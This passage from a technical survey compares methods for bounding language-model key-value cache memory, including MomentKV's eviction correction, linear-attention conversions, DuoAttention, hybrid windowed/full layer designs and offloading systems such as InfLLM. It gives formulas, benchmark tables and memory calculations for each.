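IndexMem's memory use isn't strictly bounded either. After the prompt, the cache keeps a fraction of the tokens rather than a fixed number, and the indexer stores a small key for every token it has seen. With the dimensions in the paper, these keys take about 1 KB per token for Llama-3.1-8B, which is less than a hundredth of the full cache, but their total size grows with every token. The latent memory may also be large, since a matrix of 512 by 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers takes 134 MB at 16 bits,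 as much as 1,024 ordinary cache entries. The paper's parameter count for the memory is too low for a matrix of this shape, so the one used in the experiments may have been smaller.

### Averages of what the cache has lost

Li, Li and Lan (2026), in *MOMENTKV*, propose a correction that needs no training at all. They start from an exact identity. Let $f_R$ be the attention output computed from the retained tokens alone, $f_E$ the output from the evicted tokens alone, and $w_E$ the share of attention that the evicted tokens would have received. The error caused by eviction is

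$$f-f_R=w_E\,(f_E-f_R)$$

When H2O retained 128 of 4,096 tokens on Llama-3-8B, the share of attention that was missing, $w_E$, averaged less than 0.08, but the relative error was over 20 percent. This small share had a large effect because the two outputs pointed in almost unrelated directions. Better token selection could reduce only the missing share.

MomentKV therefore estimates $f_E$. For each head it keeps the number $n$ of evicted tokens and three running sums, from which it can calculate their average key $\bar k$, their average value $\bar v$, and a matrix $\tilde S$ that records how values vary with keys. The estimate is

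$$\hat f_E=\bar v+\frac{1}{n\sqrt d}\,\tilde S\,q,\qquad \tilde S=\sum_{i}v_i\,(k_i-\bar k)^\top$$

The matrix is an outer-product memory with the average key subtracted. The system mixes the estimate with the output from the cache, weighting the estimate by an approximation of $w_E$. It also uses the sums to choose which tokens to evict, giving priority to those whose values the summary already predicts well.

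With 128 cache entries on Llama-3.1-8B, the average LongBench score was 43.21 for SnapKV and 46.38 for MomentKV, compared with 49.29 for the full cache. Most of the gain came from the correction:

| Version, 128 entries | LongBench average |
|---|---|
| SnapKV | 43.21 |
| With the new eviction rule only | 43.78 |
| With the average value only | 44.15 |
| Ada-KV | 45.03 |
| With the full correction only | 45.62 |
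| MomentKV, correction and eviction rule | 46.38 |
| Full cache | 49.29 |

MomentKV uses about 50 percent more memory than the methods it is compared with. By the paper's figures, its sums take 8.5 MB on top of the 16.8 MB for 128 cache entries. (The paper gives the overhead as 6.4 percent, which would be right for 1,024 entries.) The same total memory would hold about 193 ordinary entries. Ada-KV scored 45.03 with 128 entries and 46.79 with 256, so by interpolation it would score about 45.9 with 193, and MomentKV's lead would shrink from 1.35 points to about half a point.

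The correction also may not recover a single fact, such as a door code, even though it can preserve an average of many tokens. The formula replaces the exponential $e^{\delta}$ with $1+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the amount by which a token's score exceeds the average. This works when all scores are close together. Suppose the cache has evicted 16,000 tokens, and one of them, the needle, scores 10 above the rest. True attention would give it $e^{10}/(16{,}000+e^{10})$, or 58 percent, of the evicted tokens' weight. The formula gives it $11/16{,}000$, or 0.07 percent.

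On RULER texts of 16,000 tokens, MomentKV scored 77.2 percent with 128 cache entries, compared with 73.8 for Ada-KV and 71.5 for SnapKV. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to the correction, but they tested the two components separately only on LongBench. All three methods used the question to choose which entries to keep, so most of the needles were probably still in the cache. The paper does not break down the results by how far back the needles were.

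### Trained models converted to linear attention

A more radical approach replaces an existing model's growing cache with a matrix memory and retrains the model briefly. The converted models mostly do poorly on retrieval. In the study of very small caches discussed earlier, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared such conversions with plain sink-and-window caches that had no extra training. LoLCATs and Liger-GLA are conversions of Llama-3.1-8B that combine linear attention with a short window of exact attention. LoLCATs was retrained on 40 million tokens and Liger-GLA on 20 million. The table shows results on two of RULER's single-needle tasks, with a 512-token window in each case.

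| Percent correct | First task, 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | Third task, 1K tokens | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink-and-window cache (4+508) | 69.0 | 33.6 | 19.0 | 90.4 | 64.8 | 23.0 |
| LoLCATs | 65.6 | 24.6 | 8.8 | 51.0 | 10.6 | 5.8 |
| Liger-GLA | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The columns show text length, not distance to the needle. If needles were spread evenly through a 4,000-token text, 12.5 percent would fall inside LoLCATs' window, but LoLCATs found fewer than that on both tasks. Its linear memory evidently helped it retrieve little from outside the window and may have interfered with what it read inside.

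Longer retraining helped somewhat. QRWKV6 and QRWKV7 convert Qwen models to a recurrent design by retraining them on 350 to 700 million tokens. Both scored lower than a 4+508 cache on RULER texts of up to 16,000 tokens. QRWKV7 scored 10.9 percent against the cache's 22.7 with the 7-billion-parameter model, and QRWKV6 scored 19.3 against 26.7 with the 32-billion-parameter model. But QRWKV6 beat the cache on LongBench, 27.3 to 17.4, and QRWKV7 beat it on BABILong texts of 8,000 tokens, 48.4 to 43.6.

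The size of the memory matters for judging these results. In a small four-layer transformer, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues found that linear attention took less memory than a 512-token cache but more than a 64-token one. The RULER result reverses for the recurrent conversions when they are compared with a 4+60 cache. QRWKV7 scored 10.9 percent to the cache's 4.0, and QRWKV6 with 32 billion parameters scored 19.3 to 5.7. LoLCATs lost even to the smallest cache, 0.9 percent to 2.2.

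### Models trained with a fixed-size memory from the start

A converted model has only a few hundred million tokens in which to learn to use a fixed-size memory. A model trained with one from the start has more opportunity to learn, but it may still fail. Jelassi and colleagues trained Mamba, a recurrent model, and transformers of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the transformers' accuracy declined gradually on longer strings, while Mamba's dropped to zero almost at once. A string of 100 random letters contains only 470 bits, and in the researchers' example a state of 1,000 numbers could hold 32,000 bits, so Mamba had enough memory for the task but hadn't learned to use it.

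They found the same weakness in pretrained language models. When asked to look up a number in a phone book given in the prompt, Pythia transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models had lower perplexity. A phone book is as hard for an outer-product memory as StreamEval's lines would be, because both contain many similar entries that the memory has to keep distinct.

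Combining the two kinds of memory during training gives better results. Cabannes and colleagues built SWAX, which alternates sliding-window layers with xLSTM layers, which are recurrent and have a matrix memory. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,000 tokens, varying only the window size.

The longest window gave the worst recall. When a single needle was hidden in a text of 131,000 tokens, models with windows of 128, 256 or 512 tokens found it about 30 percent of the time, while the model with a window of 2,048 tokens almost never did. Averaged over all needle tasks and lengths, the shortest window scored 16 points higher than the longest, a relative gain of 89 percent, which implies scores of about 34 and 18.

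Most of the needles found must have come from the matrix memory, at a length eight times that of the training texts, because the windows can't account for the 30 percent. A window of 512 tokens covers 0.4 percent of such a text, and even perfect relay through all 12 window layers would reach back only about 6,100 tokens, or 5 percent of it. The retrieval figures are again averages over needle positions.

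Cabannes and colleagues attribute the effect to training. With a window of 2,048 tokens, exact attention can reach nearly everything that helps to predict the next token, so the recurrent layers learn little about retaining information. A window of 128 forces the model to use them. Choosing a model by perplexity would have meant picking the one with the worst recall, because perplexity on code was lower with the longest window (2.523) than with the shortest (2.551).

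Training with both window lengths combined the benefits of each. Each batch used a window of 128 or 2,048, chosen at random, and the last tenth of training used only the long one. The model had the lowest perplexity of all, at 2.502, and about the same needle accuracy as the short-window model. The method also improved recall at 7 billion parameters. With a different recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, a model trained this way scored 40.9 percent on needle tests with several questions, compared with 28.8 percent for a fixed long window.

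The advantage is uncertain on more realistic tasks. On LongBench, the 1.4-billion-parameter xLSTM models scored between 10.7 and 11.8 across all the window settings used in training. Gated DeltaNet scored highest with the fixed long window, at 11.4, compared with 9.9 for the random window.

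## Keeping the full history in part of the model or in slower storage

If a system keeps every key and value somewhere, any old token can still match a later query. This avoids the loss of detail in a fixed-size summary and the loss of tokens that a selection rule fails to pick, but memory use grows for as long as the stream continues. The designs below differ in how fast it grows and in whether they store the growing part in the accelerator's memory or in the computer's cheaper main memory.

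### Keeping everything and reading in chunks

KV-Fold is the full-cache method that Nadali and colleagues compared with a 4+1020 cache. It splits the text into 256-token chunks. Each chunk attends to the stored keys and values of all earlier chunks, then adds its own to the cache. Position numbers continue from one chunk to the next. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) describe reading a prompt in chunks as common practice, so the procedure itself is not new.

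Processing the input in chunks saves working memory. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B would need about 1 TB to store all its attention scores for 128K tokens at once, but at most 2.1 GB to store the scores for one chunk. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, also saves this memory because it never stores the whole table of scores, but neither method makes the cache smaller.

| Text length | Cache | Time to read the text |
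|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 4.29 GB | 13 s |
| 64K | 8.59 GB | 45 s |
| 96K | 12.88 GB | 97 s |
| 128K | 17.18 GB | 171 s |

The cache grows in proportion to the text, and the reading time grows much faster, because each chunk must be compared with more stored keys than the one before. In the direct comparison at 128K tokens, KV-Fold took 166 seconds and used 17.18 GB of cache, compared with 22 seconds and 0.13 GB for the 4+1020 cache. Including the model's parameters and working memory, KV-Fold would fill a 40 GB card at about 135,000 tokens.

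In return, the model can retrieve from anywhere in the text. Nadali and colleagues report that KV-Fold found 152 of 152 needles in texts of 16K to 128K tokens, but the trials they list add up to 164. Of those, 80 used Qwen2.5-7B at the shortest length, and each distance at 128K tokens had only three trials. When they repeated the test to compare KV-Fold with StreamingLLM, the model found two of three needles at the greatest distance, and its third answer contained no five-digit number. They combine this with the 12 earlier successes at 128K to get 14 out of 15, but only three of those 12 needles were at the greatest distance, so the combined result at that distance is five out of six. In a harder version with eight numbers hidden together in a 128K-token text, the model found all 24 over three trials.

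Reading a text in chunks with a complete cache should give the same output as reading it in a single pass, apart from rounding, because later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones. Nadali and colleagues, however, measured an average loss 0.04 to 0.12 nats higher with chunks, and switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers reduced the difference by only 3 percent. They believe that chunking moves the model into a slightly different but stable way of attending. But a difference that remains at higher precision more likely comes from the software, such as how it numbers positions or masks tokens.

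Storing each number in fewer bits slows the cache's growth. At the greatest distance, the model found 13 of 14 needles with 8-bit numbers and 24 of 33 with 4-bit numbers.

### Full memory only for the heads that retrieve

Only some attention heads need the distant text. DuoAttention divides a model's heads into retrieval heads, which keep all keys and values, and streaming heads, which get a sink-and-window cache. The paper defines a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when it can attend only to sinks and recent tokens.

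Xiao and colleagues find these heads by training one number per key-value head, a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and leaving the model itself unchanged. The gate mixes the two kinds of attention:

$$o=\alpha\,o_{\text{full}}+(1-\alpha)\,o_{\text{sink+window}}$$

All gates start at 1. The training texts are long passages from books with ten random 32-word sequences hidden in them, which the model has to repeat at the end. Training minimises

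$$\frac1N\sum\lVert H_{\text{full}}-H_{\text{mixed}}\rVert^2+0.05\sum_{\text{heads}}|\alpha|$$

where $H$ is the model's last hidden vector at each token of the repeated sequences, with full attention and with the mixture. The first term penalises any change in the output, and the second pushes every gate towards zero. A gate stays high only if restricting its head would damage the recall. After 2,000 steps, which take several hours on eight accelerators, the heads with the highest gates become retrieval heads.

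Ordinary text works less well for this training because most of its tokens are easy to predict from nearby words, no matter which heads can see the distant text. Choosing heads by where their attention goes, which ignores the values and the effect on the final output, also gave clearly worse results.

The share of heads that need the full cache depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues kept it for 25 percent of heads in Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, the model from the StreamEval distance test, and 50 percent in a version of Llama-3-8B trained on texts of up to a million tokens. The second model uses grouped-query attention. If any of the four query heads in a group needs the full cache, the system has to keep it for the whole group, which probably explains the higher share.

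In the needle test, both models did about as well as with full attention at all depths, and the second did so in texts of up to 1,048,000 tokens. StreamingLLM, H2O and TOVA failed at many depths with the same total cache. The paper shows these results only as coloured grids, and the test closely resembles the recall task used to select the heads. LongBench is a more independent check, and the table gives average scores.

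| | Full cache | DuoAttention | TOVA | H2O | Sink-and-window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-32K, 25% of the cache | 37.5 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, 50% of the cache | 40.1 | 40.2 | 35.6 | 35.8 | 32.3 |

The Llama-3 model's average score did not drop when half of its attention heads kept the full history. The Llama-2 model's average fell by three points when a quarter of its heads did, and its score on one set of English questions about documents fell from 34.0 to 25.5.

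Attention heads do not divide neatly into those that retrieve and those that do not. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded what all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended to in passages of 2,048 tokens, and classed 1,005 of them as diffuse because their attention served several purposes at once. A threshold on the gates therefore splits a continuous range, and some heads just below it probably do a little retrieval.

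DuoAttention slows the cache's growth but does not cap its size. If half of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B kept the full history, each token would still add 65,536 bytes, and those heads would need 8.6 GB at 128K tokens. The streaming heads would need about 0.02 GB at any length. Xiao and colleagues combined DuoAttention with 8-bit parameters and a 4-bit cache to fit 3.3 million tokens on one 80 GB accelerator, 6.4 times as many as with a full 16-bit cache.

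### Models that alternate windowed and full layers

DuoAttention sorts heads after training. A developer can instead decide before training which layers attend to the full history, so that the model learns to work with that division. Many recent open models combine full-attention layers with windowed layers, which attend only to recent tokens. The table's layer counts for gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B come from *Graphical einops* (2026), and those for Muse Glimmer come from Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

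| Model | Windowed layers | Window | Full layers | Share of layers whose cache keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 128 tokens | 18 | 50% |
| Muse Glimmer | 39 | 2,048 tokens | 13 | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 1,024 tokens | 10 | 17% |

Muse Glimmer repeats a pattern of three windowed layers and one full layer 13 times. The windowed layers use rotary positions. The full layers use no position encoding, so distant tokens don't introduce unfamiliar rotation angles there. The windowed layers must also stay stable after the first tokens leave their windows. To help with this, Muse Glimmer uses gated attention, which weakens attention sinks, and gpt-oss uses learned sinks that eviction cannot remove.

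For a model with $L_f$ full layers, $L_w$ windowed layers, a window of $W$ tokens and $c$ bytes per token and layer, the cache after $T$ tokens takes

$$M(T)=c\,\big(L_f\,T+L_w\min(T,W)\big)$$

The second term stops growing at $T=W$, while the first never does. According to *Optime 30B*, a model page that reproduces Muse Glimmer's specifications, each layer has two key-value heads of 128 dimensions. At 2 bytes per number, $c$ is $2\times128\times2\times2=1{,}024$ bytes, and at 128K tokens the sum is

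$$1{,}024\times(13\times131{,}072+39\times2{,}048)\approx1.83\ \text{GB}$$

| Text length | 13 full layers | 39 windowed layers | Total | If all 52 layers were full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 0.44 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.52 GB | 1.74 GB |
| 128K | 1.74 GB | 0.08 GB | 1.83 GB | 6.98 GB |
| 1 million | 13.31 GB | 0.08 GB | 13.39 GB | 53.25 GB |

At 128K tokens, the full layers account for 96 percent of the cache, so beyond that length the total grows almost in proportion to the text. The mix shrinks the cache by at most a factor of four. The last row is hypothetical because Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* gives the model's limit as 131K tokens. Much of the remaining difference from Llama-3.1-8B comes from the model's small number of key-value heads. With Llama's dimensions, a 3-to-1 mix would need 4.5 GB at 128K tokens.

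Even at this slower rate, the cache can grow large. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) considers a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and the layer pattern of gpt-oss. Each token would take about 49,000 bytes, so one user's history of 5 million tokens would take 246 GB.

A full layer can read the original keys and values from any distance. DeLise and Cromelin found that Muse Glimmer can also relay information past its cache, but its full layers make this unnecessary in normal use. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) reports that turning every full layer into a windowed one usually does serious damage to quality, so its method converts only those full layers of gpt-oss-120b that can work with a window of 8,192 tokens.

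Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, compared the layouts by training models of 205 million parameters on the same data, with texts of 8,000 tokens and windows of 128. In a retrieval test with four options, the model with only windowed layers was right 54.3 percent of the time, the one with only full-attention layers 69.8 percent, and the one with three windowed layers for each full layer 76.5 percent. The mixed model also had slightly lower perplexity than the full-attention model (21.29 against 21.52). It is unclear why fewer full layers should improve retrieval, and these models are very small. But a model with 2 billion parameters, full attention in every fourth layer and a similar short-range pattern in the others also beat its full-attention counterpart, by 5 points on a needle test. At 512K tokens, its cache took 1.25 GiB instead of 5.00, as expected with full attention in a quarter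 of the layers.

### Moving old entries to ordinary memory

The last design keeps only a small cache on the accelerator and moves older entries to the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper but slower to reach. The system fetches old entries when they seem relevant. Unlike an eviction rule, it can select entries after the question arrives.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfLLM* (the first author is Chaojun Xiao, not StreamingLLM's Guangxuan Xiao), apply this to existing models without training. Their system works as follows:

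1. **Read.** The model reads the text in chunks of 512 tokens and keeps the first 128 tokens and the latest 4,000 or so on the accelerator.
2. **Store.** The system groups the tokens that leave this window into blocks of 128 and moves them to main memory.
3. **Label.** It picks four tokens to represent each block and leaves a copy of their keys on the accelerator. The score of token $m$ is its average match with the $w$ queries that follow it, where $w$ is the size of the window: $r_m=\frac1w\sum_{j=1}^{w}q_{m+j}\cdot k_m$.
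4. **Search.** At every step, each layer compares the current queries with the representative keys and adds up the dot products for each block.
5. **Fetch.** The system loads the blocks with the highest totals, 96 for Mistral-7B and 32 for Llama-3-8B, unless they are still on the accelerator from an earlier step.
6. **Attend.** The layer attends to the first tokens, the fetched blocks and the recent window. All fetched tokens count as one window length away, so no distance exceeds what the model saw in training.

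The choice of representatives depends on attention from nearby text, as do the scores in some eviction methods. A poor choice does less harm here than in eviction, because the block is still stored, though it becomes hard to find.

With Mistral-7B, InfLLM found a five-digit passkey in all 50 texts at each length up to 1,024,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, it used about 26 GB of accelerator memory, a third of what full attention needed, and took about a third less time. Consecutive tokens often use the same blocks, so the system rarely has to wait for a transfer.

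Results vary much more when the text contains many similar entries. The table covers three retrieval tasks from ∞-Bench, whose texts average 145,000 tokens. In the last task, the model must find the value for a given key among many key-value pairs, much as in StreamEval.

| Percent correct | Passkey | Long number | Key-value pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, sink-and-window cache | 28.8 | 28.5 | 0.2 |
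| Mistral-7B, InfLLM | 100 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, InfLLM | 100 | 99.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on long texts, InfLLM | 100 | 100 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on long texts, full attention | 100 | 99.8 | 23.2 |
| Vicuna, InfLLM | 99.2 | 81.7 | 0.6 |

The correct pair is always in main memory, so a failure means that the system didn't fetch it or the model couldn't use it. Mistral fetched three times as many blocks as Llama, which gave it an advantage. But the two versions of Llama-3 had the same fetching budget, and further training on long texts raised accuracy from 5.0 to 55.8 percent, so the model's own keys and queries matter a great deal. Xiao and colleagues likewise attribute Vicuna's failure to hidden vectors that cannot separate the right entry from so much noise.

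Fetching blocks while the model reads the input also improves accuracy. When the system fetched them only while the model wrote its answer, Mistral's accuracy on the key-value task fell from 96.8 to 85.2 percent.

Oskin uses an index of words instead of comparing keys. The accelerator holds the first 128 tokens and the latest 8,192, and has another 16,384 slots for older text. Main memory holds everything else. The index lists the last 16 places where each unusual word occurred. Before the model reads a question, the system looks up the question's unusual words and loads the sentences that contain them, which takes about 0.2 seconds. If the model writes an unusual word in its answer, the system fetches the sentences for that word and has the model reread the question, which takes 31 to 37 milliseconds.

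Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each found a single needle in at least 99 of 100 trials at every length from 32K to a million tokens. The next table compares this system with full attention and with a cache of recent tokens that uses the same amount of accelerator memory.

| Llama-3.1-8B at 128K tokens, percent | Fetching by word | Full attention | Recent tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | 100 | 100 | 11 |
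| One of three similar needles | 94 | 87 | 8 |
| Question that needs two steps | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| RULER, average of 13 tasks | 70.8 | 69.9 | 21.9 |
| RULER, chains of variables | 62.0 | 82.2 | 24.4 |
| RULER, first question-answering task | 41.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |

Although the averages are equal, scores on two tasks fell by about 20 points. In a chain such as X2 = X1, the question names only one end, so the system has to find each link before it can look up the next. Mistral-7B had a similar problem with two-step questions at 32K tokens, answering 66 percent correctly with fetching and 91 percent with full attention.

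Fetching the right passage too late also fails. When three similar passages competed with the right one, the model answered 53 of 56 questions correctly if the right passage was in the cache before it read the question. If that passage arrived after the key word in the question, the model answered none correctly. The system therefore makes the model reread the question after each later fetch.

A word index doesn't help when the question describes something without using any of the words the text uses for it. Full attention doesn't solve this either. In Oskin's tests, models with up to 70 billion parameters answered such questions correctly 95 percent of the time when the text was near the question, but 0 to 16 percent of the time at 32K and 128K tokens. Asking the model to name the thing first helped, because the name gives attention or the index a word to match. With full attention, Llama-3.1-8B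 improved from 13 to 61 correct answers out of 81.

In Oskin's system, rounding errors in the sink tokens' keys hurt retrieval at a million tokens. The system stores keys already rotated and rotates the sink tokens' keys a little further each time the window moves, about 8,100 times in all. The errors accumulated until these keys pointed in a quite different direction, and Mistral-7B found only 9 of 16 needles. It found all 16 when the system copied the original keys back from main memory at each move. StreamingLLM avoids the error because it stores keys unrotated.

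### What stays bounded

The memory figures below are calculations for the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the 3-to-1 mix is hypothetical.

| Design | What grows on the accelerator | Cache there at 128K tokens | What the system fetches | Retrieval at long distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-Fold | the cache of every head and layer | 17.2 GB | nothing | 5 of 6 needles at about 131,000 tokens |
| DuoAttention, half of the heads | the cache of the retrieval heads | 8.6 GB | nothing | close to full attention up to 1 million tokens |
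| 3-to-1 mix of layers | the cache of the full layers | 4.5 GB | nothing | better than full attention in small models at 8,000 tokens |
| Oskin's word index | nothing | 3.3 GB | sentences that share unusual words with the question or answer | 100 of 100 needles at 1 million tokens; weak on chains |
| InfLLM | a few keys per block | about 1.4 GB | blocks whose representative keys match | all passkeys at 1 million tokens; 0.6 to 97% on key-value pairs, depending on the model |

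KV-Fold, DuoAttention and mixed layers do not bound memory use. Oskin's system bounds only accelerator memory. InfLLM comes close to doing the same, but its representative keys add about 2 KB per token, or 2 GB per million tokens, unless the system moves them to main memory too.

If a server log produces 100 tokens per second and an 80 GB accelerator has about 64 GB left after loading the parameters, the complete cache would fill the accelerator in 1.4 hours, DuoAttention's in 2.7 hours and the 3-to-1 mix's in 5.4 hours, even if the model could handle texts of that length. Oskin's system adds 131 KB per token to main memory, so it would fill a terabyte in 21 hours. Oskin found that Mistral-7B could still retrieve needles from entries compressed to 29 KB per token, which would extend that time to four days.

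When main memory is full, the system must again choose what to evict without knowing the next question. Oskin tested this on million-token texts by limiting the store to about half of the text and deleting the sentences the model had used least. The model then found 8 of 16 needles, down from all 16. No question had yet needed any of the deleted sentences.
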